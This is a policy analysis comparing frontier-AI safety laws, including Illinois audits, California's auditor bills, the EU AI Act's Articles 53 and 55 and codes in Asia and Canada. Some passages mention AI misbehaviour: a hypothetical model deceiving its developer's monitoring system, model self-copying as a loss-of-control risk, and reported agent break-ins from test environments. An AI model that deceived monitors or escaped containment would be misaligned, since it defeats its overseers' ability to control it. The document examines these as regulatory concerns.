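The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how they work:

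1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of using experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
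3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a step beyond documents that developers write about themselves. That is right as far as honesty is concerned, because a company that promises twelve tests and runs eleven is much more likely to get caught if an auditor with access to its files checks every year. The public report also gives customers better evidence than the company's own word.

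The audit does much less about weak plans, because the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is any good. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including the duty to follow its framework, and recommends ways to comply better. The company that promised only to "assess risks as appropriate" could get a clean report. The auditor also does not have to test the model, so an Illinois audit does not replace the outside experts in pledge 1, though it could show whether a company that promised to use such experts did so.

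Illinois's duty to publish and follow a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. Auditors working early that year would have almost no compliance record under Illinois law to examine, so the first informative reports will probably come in late 2028 or 2029.

A developer may instead comply with federal rules that Illinois has recognized as equivalent, but the state can recognize only rules that require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. If Congress passed a law with weaker audits and did not preempt the states, complying with it would not satisfy Illinois law. California's corresponding provision covers only incident reports.

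### California's rules for the auditors

California's SB 53 left outside checks almost entirely up to developers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on such checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to hire anyone to carry them out.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and on what grounds they could lose the designation. Among other things, it must consider their technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. Designated organizations will report on their methods every year. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to use a designated organization or undergo an audit to operate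 in California.

As it stood in July, the bill would have created a commission on AI standards and provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. Such a standard could have addressed the weak-plan problem by giving auditors something to measure a company against other than its own promises. The final law contains neither the commission nor a separate advanced standard.

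A developer still has a reason to hire an approved organization voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use a serious audit as evidence of care, though a court could still rule against the developer. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That description is fair, but the assessments are voluntary.

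AB 1405 regulates auditors more firmly. The state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out covered AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business relationship would likely impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry. Accountants already licensed in California are exempt from some of these requirements.

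Illinois will require audits a year before California requires auditors to register. California is setting up a system to supervise auditors, but it does not yet require its frontier developers to use them. If it later made audits compulsory, California would already have much of the system it needed.

### What one developer would owe

Consider a company with $600 million in revenue last year that releases a model trained with 3×10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer in all three states, because it exceeds the revenue threshold by $100 million and used three times the threshold amount of computation. If it had released the model on 1 December 2026, it would have owed duties only in California. If it releases the model in March 2027, it owes the following:

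| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a report with the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
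| Report imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each |

The company could probably use the same framework and report for all three states, since the required contents are nearly identical. The risk summaries in Illinois's report are supposed to describe assessments under the company's framework, but Illinois does not yet require a framework in 2027. The company should be able to use the one it already has for California.

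The different deadlines would matter most in an emergency. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027 the company's staff find convincing evidence that the model has been deceiving their monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 22 June. If the model also poses an imminent risk of death, the company must alert the appropriate authorities by Tuesday morning.

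A $1 million penalty in California would be about 0.17% of the company's annual revenue, and a $3 million penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois would be 0.5%. These amounts would not worry a company of this size much unless a court counted many separate violations. A lawsuit by an attorney general over broken safety promises would probably worry it more.

If the company's revenue had been $400 million, it would still have to publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but it would not need a framework, a registration or an auditor. If it trained a separate, smaller model with 8×10^25 operations, that model would fall below the threshold in all three states, even if millions of people used it.

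## How closely do the EU's duties for general-purpose AI match the promises?

The EU's AI Act makes more of pledge 1 (red-teaming) compulsory than the laws of California, New York and Illinois do. A company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU must test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to a regulator that can fine the company. The Act does less for pledge 6 (public reports), because most of the documents it requires go to regulators and business customers. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

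### Which models the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company has no office in Europe. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text, which sets basic duties for all such models and further duties for the most capable ones.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. California's threshold is a thousand times higher. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires the developer of any general-purpose model to:

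- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

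A developer that releases a model and its weights under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to fall under Article 55.

Article 55's further duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A developer can avoid California's frontier rules by staying just under the computation threshold, but doing so is a less reliable way to avoid the EU's duties.

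Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not come under these rules until 2 August 2027, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). A developer that released a model in July 2025 therefore got two years longer to comply than one that released a similar model a month later.

Three of the 2023 pledges have fairly close counterparts among these duties:

| Pledge | Closest EU duty | Which models | Who gets the information |
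|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Evaluate and adversarially test the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Authorities, on request |
| 2. Sharing information | Notify the Commission of the model; report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | The Commission and, for incidents, national authorities where appropriate |
| 6. Public reports | Document the model's testing, capabilities and limitations | All, with the open-source exemption | Authorities and companies that build on the model |

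Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which concerns pledge 3, on protecting model weights.

### A duty to test

Under Article 55, a developer must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", which the 2023 pledges called red-teaming. The testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and a separate clause requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" such risks at EU level.

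EU law requires developers to test general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whereas Executive Order 14110 only required companies to report tests they had chosen to run.

Article 55 also narrows the largest gap in pledge 1, which let a company find a danger and release the model anyway. If a developer's tests show that its model helps novices grow a pathogen, the developer must reduce the risk, but the Act doesn't specify by how much. If new safeguards stop nine out of ten dangerous requests, the developer could claim to have mitigated the risk, and the AI Office could reply that one in ten is far too many. The developer also doesn't need approval to release the model.

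The phrase "state of the art" gives regulators a standard other than the company's own plan. In California, a developer with a vague plan may comply with SB 53 after running only two tests. In the EU, officials could object that two tests are no longer adequate because competitors run a dozen. The developer could dispute what the state of the art is, which is a weakness of the standard because testing methods change every few months. But the developer could not settle the question by citing its own promises.

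The tests also cover subjects closer to pledge 1 than those in the American laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission expects developers to address risks of large-scale harm. These include cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological incidents, manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, and threats to fundamental rights. Loss of control could include a model copying itself, which pledge 1 mentions.

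Because EU law includes risks to fundamental rights, it covers some of the societal risks that Biden's reporting duty and the state laws left out. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so the developer of a model with systemic risk would arguably have to consider biased hiring decisions, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover. The harm would have to be large-scale, so an occasional biased answer would probably not be enough.

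Article 55 is weaker than the 2023 pledge on independent testing. The companies promised to use outside experts as well as their own staff, but the article does not mention outside testers, so a developer could in principle do all the required testing itself. The AI Office seems to care about the difference, since it has asked developers about independent external evaluations.

### Reporting incidents

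Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. Developers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, whereas Pledge 2 did not commit any company to tell a government anything specific.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

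- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much wider than California's list. If a medical chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug and the patient died, the death could count as a serious incident in the EU, because the chatbot's error led to it at least indirectly. The developer of the underlying model would then have to report what it knew. SB 53 would not require a report, because no catastrophic risk materialized, nobody lost control of the model, and the model did not leak or deceive its developer.

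The EU's deadline, "without undue delay," is less precise than California's 15 days or the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. A developer that spends two weeks investigating might be acting responsibly or stalling, depending on how clear the evidence was at the start.

The other half of pledge 2 was sharing information between companies, which the EU rules only partly require. A developer must inform the companies that build on its model, but Articles 53 and 55 do not require it to warn rival developers about a new danger or a new way around safeguards.

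### What the public gets to see

EU law requires developers to document much of what the companies promised in pledge 6 to publish. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on a model has a right to information about the model's limitations, and the AI Office can demand the test results. Articles 53 and 55 give the bank's customers, journalists and university researchers no right to either, and authorities must keep what they obtain under those articles confidential.

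Article 53 requires developers to publish only one document, a summary of training content, which is a subject pledge 6 did not mention. The summary may help a novelist find out whether a developer used her books, but it doesn't cover what the model can do, such as whether it can help someone plan a cyberattack. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so the public can at least learn which models come under the stricter rules.

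A decent argument for this arrangement is that a regulator with the full documentation may learn more than the public would from a heavily edited report. Developers have reasons to leave dangerous details out of public reports, and pledge 6 allowed them to. But the arrangement leaves the public dependent on the regulator to read the documentation and act, and it gives developers less reason to fear embarrassment.

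California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Europeans can read these summaries too, but SB 53 doesn't require them for models that exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

### One model under two thresholds

A company plans to train a model using 5×10^25 operations and has never trained a larger one. That amount of computation is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and half of California's threshold for a frontier model.

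A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. On a cluster running at 40% of a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, a training run of about fourteen and a half days would pass that threshold on the third day. But the company would know the size of the run when it approved the plan, so the two weeks would start then. The EU therefore requires companies to tell the government about large models early, as Biden's order tried to do.

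If the company sells the model in the EU, it owes the following there and in the United States:

| Duty | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the government of the model | Yes | No |
| Test the model and mitigate systemic risks | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Give documentation to authorities on request | Yes | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Not under the frontier AI laws |
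| Publish a safety plan or the results of risk assessments | Not under Articles 53 and 55 | No |

A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market there.

In the last row, the AI Office could read the company's red-team results, but none of these provisions would require the company to publish them. By contrast, under pledge 6 the company would have promised to publish them if the model was a significant release within the pledge's scope.

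If the company doubles its planned computation to slightly more than 10^26 operations, it also becomes a frontier developer in the three states, with the heavier duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million. If it keeps this larger model for its own staff in California, state law applies but the EU's duties probably do not, because the company has not put the model on the EU market. SB 53 requires a large developer to give the state a summary of the risks of such internal use.

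### What signing the Code of Practice does

Article 55 leaves open questions such as which tests are adequate and how to manage the risks they reveal. The 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to answer them. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage such codes and aim to ensure that they contain specific commitments, with performance measures where appropriate, and that participants report regularly on what they have done. The White House set up nothing comparable for the 2023 pledges.

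The code has three chapters. The safety and security chapter helps developers of models with systemic risk meet Article 55. The other two help developers meet the documentation and copyright duties, which apply more widely.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a signatory may rely on it to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standard covers its duties. The code carries less legal weight, so the AI Office can still investigate a signatory. A company that uses neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

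A developer that releases a model with systemic risk owes the same duties under Article 55 whether or not it signs the code. If it signs, it follows the code's methods and sends the AI Office the resulting documents. If it refuses, it has to explain why its own methods are just as good. Those methods could also be better than the code's, in which case the refusal would not leave the public worse off.

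Signing the code can also affect a fine, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A developer that signed could ask for leniency if it kept to the code in good faith, but would have a weak case if it ignored its commitments.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the code of practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on documentation and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign any of the code.

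At least five of the seven companies that made the first White House pledges in July 2023 have also signed the EU code. Meta made the White House pledges, which carried no penalty, but refused to sign the EU code, which is tied to enforceable law. Articles 53 and 55 still apply to Meta. This is the biggest difference from the 2023 pledges, under which a company that didn't sign had no obligations.

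### The Commission's powers

During the first year, the AI Office could only receive information from developers and hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It planned to continue these dialogues after August 2026 as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can now take several further steps if dialogue is not enough.

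The European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, but only with the developers' agreement.

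If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to mitigate it. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the companies offered a government these powers in 2023.

The Commission can also make a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding. The developer of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce that risk while discussing a possible measure with the Commission, which can then make them binding and close the matter. With this power, Biden's officials could have held a company to its promise to use outside red-teamers.

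The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

The Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

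The people most likely to notice a problem have separate ways to report it. Engineers and contractors who work with a developer can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build on its models can complain to the Commission, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The public complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a user cannot use it to report a developer they think skipped its safety tests.

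A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. This gives outsiders some influence over which models the Commission examines, though the Commission still decides what to do.

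### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he may have seen the requests, but he may also favour the providers' side.

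One set of requests concerned safety and security, specifically how developers protect their models, use independent external evaluators and monitor models already on the market. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

More than a year after the duty to publish a summary took effect, over 30 companies had apparently not complied, or at least had not explained themselves. Some may have believed they were exempt, for example because all their models were on the market before August 2025. But the duty seems to have had limited effect on these companies while nobody could enforce it.

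The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request when the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, but they risk a fine if they answer incorrectly. The article on general-purpose models appears stricter, because under it the provider "shall supply the information requested". A developer that ignored such a request would take a considerable risk.

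On 14 October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's break-ins by the two companies' AI agents. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. These are probably the August requests on safety, since Virkkunen listed the same subjects.

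Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins at all. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model reaches the market, and the agents broke out during tests. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over an accident with an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

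The exclusion is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. The Act says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be isolated but had live internet access by mistake, so officials might try to apply that provision, though this would be a weak argument because nobody intended the tests to be real-world.

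It is also uncertain how firmly the Commission will act. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

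The Commission also has to consider the US government's reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all American, so a large fine for one of them under the AI Act would probably get a similar response.

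## Did the promises become law in other countries?

Mostly, they did not. Canada, the G7 and the hosts of the AI Seoul Summit each produced a voluntary code that repeats most or all of the eight pledges. A South Korean law that took effect in January 2026 makes parts of pledge 1 (red-teaming) and pledge 2 (sharing information) compulsory, but the government has postponed almost all enforcement. Japan passed an AI law without penalties, Canada's AI bill lapsed, and the UK had not announced a bill on frontier AI by September 2026.

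### Three more voluntary codes

The White House consulted governments including Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK before it announced the commitments in July 2023. Each of these four later wrote or hosted its own voluntary code.

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI came first. Industry minister François-Philippe Champagne launched it on 27 September 2023 (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI*, 2023), about two weeks after the second group of companies signed the White House pledges. The G7 published its Hiroshima code on 30 October, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024.

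| Pledge | Canada's code | G7 Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Yes, plus outside audits before public release | Yes, by insiders and outsiders | Yes, for "severe and novel threats" |
| 2. Sharing information | With firms in complementary roles | With companies, governments and researchers | "Work toward" it, as in 2023 |
| 3. Protecting model weights | General cybersecurity only | Yes | Yes |
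| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | No, only channels for outside feedback | Encouraged | Yes |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | Yes, starting with sound and pictures | Yes, where technically feasible | Sound and pictures |
| 6. Public reports | Yes, plus the types of training data | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Tests for bias; support for research | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |

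Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) divides the work between a system's developer and the firm that operates it. If a bank runs a chatbot built on another company's model, the developer red-teams the model and keeps a database of reported incidents, while the bank watches for harmful uses and tells the developer about them. Signatories also promise to put the necessary safeguards in place before deployment, a promise that Pledge 1 does not include.

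The Canadian government intended the code to be temporary. The same department's *Question Period Note* (2024) calls it "a critical bridge" to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, much as the White House had called its commitments a bridge to government action. Based on figures in National Law Review's *Canada Announces Refreshed Advisory Council*, the code had 46 signatories by March 2025, including Cohere, which had also signed the White House pledges. But the act never passed, so it did not make any part of the code binding.

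The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* follows the White House text almost word for word in places, such as the clause on insider-threat programs. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on the July pledges so that they would apply globally.

The G7 also filled several gaps. It added nuclear weapons, disinformation and models that train other models to the list of risks. It asked companies to reduce the risks they find, watch for misuse after release, and disclose their risk management policies. It also said they should not deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", although the code doesn't define "substantial". Most of the code's eleven actions are worded with "should", "where appropriate" or "encouraged", so a company could do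 very little and still claim to follow it.

The G7 governments promised to work with the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, on ways to monitor companies' conduct. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the G7 code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The common questions make companies easier to compare than they were under the 2023 pledges, when each company wrote its own account or none. But both the scheme and the code remain voluntary.

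### What Seoul added

Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had also made the White House pledges. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

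The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates all eight pledges in a single sentence of its preamble. The companies then promise several things that the White House had not obtained:

1. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses whether a model has reached those thresholds, or how close it is.
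3. It explains how it will keep the risk below them.
4. If it can't, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework containing all this before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

The fourth promise addresses the biggest weakness of pledge 1. A company might decide, for example, that a model is too dangerous if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that the model gives such help and no safeguard prevents it, the company has promised not to release the model. But the company sets this threshold itself, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

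At the summit, 27 nations made a similar promise to each other, agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed only to work on proposals, so the agreement gave the companies no common threshold to meet.

Part of the Seoul text has a binding counterpart in US state law. California now requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois soon will too. A developer that writes its Seoul threshold into that framework can face penalties for ignoring it. But none of the three states requires developers to promise not to release a dangerous model, so a developer can leave that promise out of its framework and keep it voluntary.

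### South Korea's duties for large models

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to models that meet three criteria, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A model must have been trained using at least 10^26 operations, represent state-of-the-art technology, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

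Korea's computation threshold is almost the same as California's and ten times the EU's. The Korean test is narrower than California's because it also requires state-of-the-art technology. A model that newer ones have overtaken may no longer qualify in Korea, however many people use it, but would still count as a frontier model in California.

Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, and to set up a system for managing them. The developer must then send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). It does not have to disclose them to the public.

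The ministry's guidelines add detail. According to Eichen, they call for developers to draw on red-team testing, research and past incidents to identify risks, which include bias as well as security flaws and misuse. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should assess the risks. The developer should update the assessment every quarter and repeat it after adding a safeguard, to check that the safeguard works. The guidelines are considerably more specific than pledge 1, but they are not legally binding.

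Sources differ on the deadlines for reporting safety incidents. According to Eichen, a developer must alert the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, report on its initial response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which describes a draft of the ministry's safety notice, mentions only a seven-day deadline. The ministry may have changed the draft, or Baker Botts may have left out the other deadlines.

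The notice was still a draft in late August 2026. In a comment dated 24 August, the software trade group BSA asked the ministry to delay it until work on revising the act was finished (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). Developers were thus under a general duty for at least seven months without final rules on how to carry it out.

### What a foreign developer would risk

Foreign companies are covered if their AI systems may affect users in South Korea. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they exceed any one of three thresholds. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives these as total revenue of about $662 million, AI revenue of about $6.6 million, or a million daily Korean users. For example, a Californian company with no Korean office might offer a model there that meets all three criteria and have $600 million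 in revenue, nearly all of it from AI services. It would need a representative because its AI revenue is far above the second threshold, even though its total revenue is below the first.

If the company determines on 1 March 2027 that its model meets the criteria, it has three months, until 1 June, to send its safety documents to the ministry. According to Eichen, the deadline runs from that determination, not from the model's release. The ministry could therefore receive the documents weeks after Koreans start using the model. California requires a public report by the day of release.

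If the company never assesses the risks, the ministry can investigate and order it to correct the violation. The maximum fine is KRW 30 million (about $20,000 at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate), which is about 0.003% of the company's revenue and a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users that a service is based on AI, failing to appoint a representative, and ignoring an order from the minister. Skipping the risk assessment is not on the list, so the company would probably be fined only if it also defied an order to carry one out.

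Penalties are unlikely for now. South Korea's ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, lasting until January 2027 at the earliest, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend it. Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders in the meantime. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration describe a broader pause that also covers most investigations, with exceptions for serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Under that broader pause, the ministry would probably not act against a developer that quietly neglected its duties unless serious harm resulted.

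*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) argues that South Korea at first moved toward an EU-style framework. The country's duties for large models resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but its fines are much smaller, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists as one of the main differences between the two laws. South Korea also requires companies to label AI-generated content, which corresponds to pledge 5.

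### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI act, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), in May 2025. As the title indicates, the act is meant to encourage AI. Article 1 treats AI as a fundamental technology for developing the country's economy and society. The chapters after the general provisions cover the government's own measures, a national AI plan and a strategic headquarters to coordinate the work. The act has no chapter on penalties.

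The act requires businesses that use AI or offer AI services to cooperate with government policy, but it doesn't require developers to test models, report incidents or publish anything about safety. If someone uses AI in a way that harms people's rights, the government can study the case and offer guidance or advice. Companies may well follow it, since few want a public dispute with a ministry, but the act provides no fine for those that don't.

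Japan, which led the G7's work on the Hiroshima code, chose to deal with the subjects of the 2023 pledges through voluntary codes, guidance and existing laws. Supporters can point out that detailed rules for AI go out of date quickly, but a Japanese developer that ignores the Hiroshima code breaks no law by doing so.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's 2023 voluntary code was supposed to lead to a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act was part of a larger bill, C-27, which died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election. According to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, a government that wanted to revive the act would have to introduce a new bill. The OECD's policy database still describes the code as a voluntary commitment in *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), an entry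 updated in July 2026.

In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the UK's new Labour government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not announced a bill. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but like CAISI in the United States, it relies on developers' cooperation. General laws on data protection and consumer protection still apply to AI companies in both countries.

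### How much the rest of the world requires

No law specific to frontier models would require a company that sold one only in Japan or the UK to test it, report incidents or disclose safety information. The same was true in Canada under the voluntary code. South Korean law requires, at least formally, risk assessment, incident response and disclosure to the government.

Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These duties apply regardless of how much computation a company used in training. They largely concern the content a service gives the public, whereas pledge 1 focused more on dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons.

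Most frontier developers sell in more than one country, so foreign law often imposes duties on them that their own country's law does not. A British company that offers people in the EU a model trained with 2×10^25 operations must test it and reduce systemic risks there, even though the UK has no equivalent rule. If the company later offers South Koreans a state-of-the-art model trained with 2×10^26 operations, it may also have to give the ministry a risk assessment. Neither the EU's Articles 53 and 55 nor South Korea's Article 32 requires the company to show the British public its test results.

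## Who must now protect model weights from theft?

Among the laws on frontier AI, only the EU's AI Act directly requires developers to secure their model weights. In pledge 3, the companies promised to restrict access to unreleased weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. Three US states have turned the pledge into a duty to follow a published plan, but only California's law is in force so far. The federal government came closest to the pledge's wording in an export rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and removed in November 2026.

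| Measure | Words on security | Kind of duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights" | Duty to disclose | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | "Model weights must be stored on dedicated devices" | Duty to act, for exported weights | BIS removed it in November 2026 |
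| California's SB 1047 | "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" | Duty to act | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Duty to follow a published plan | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Duty to follow a published plan | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
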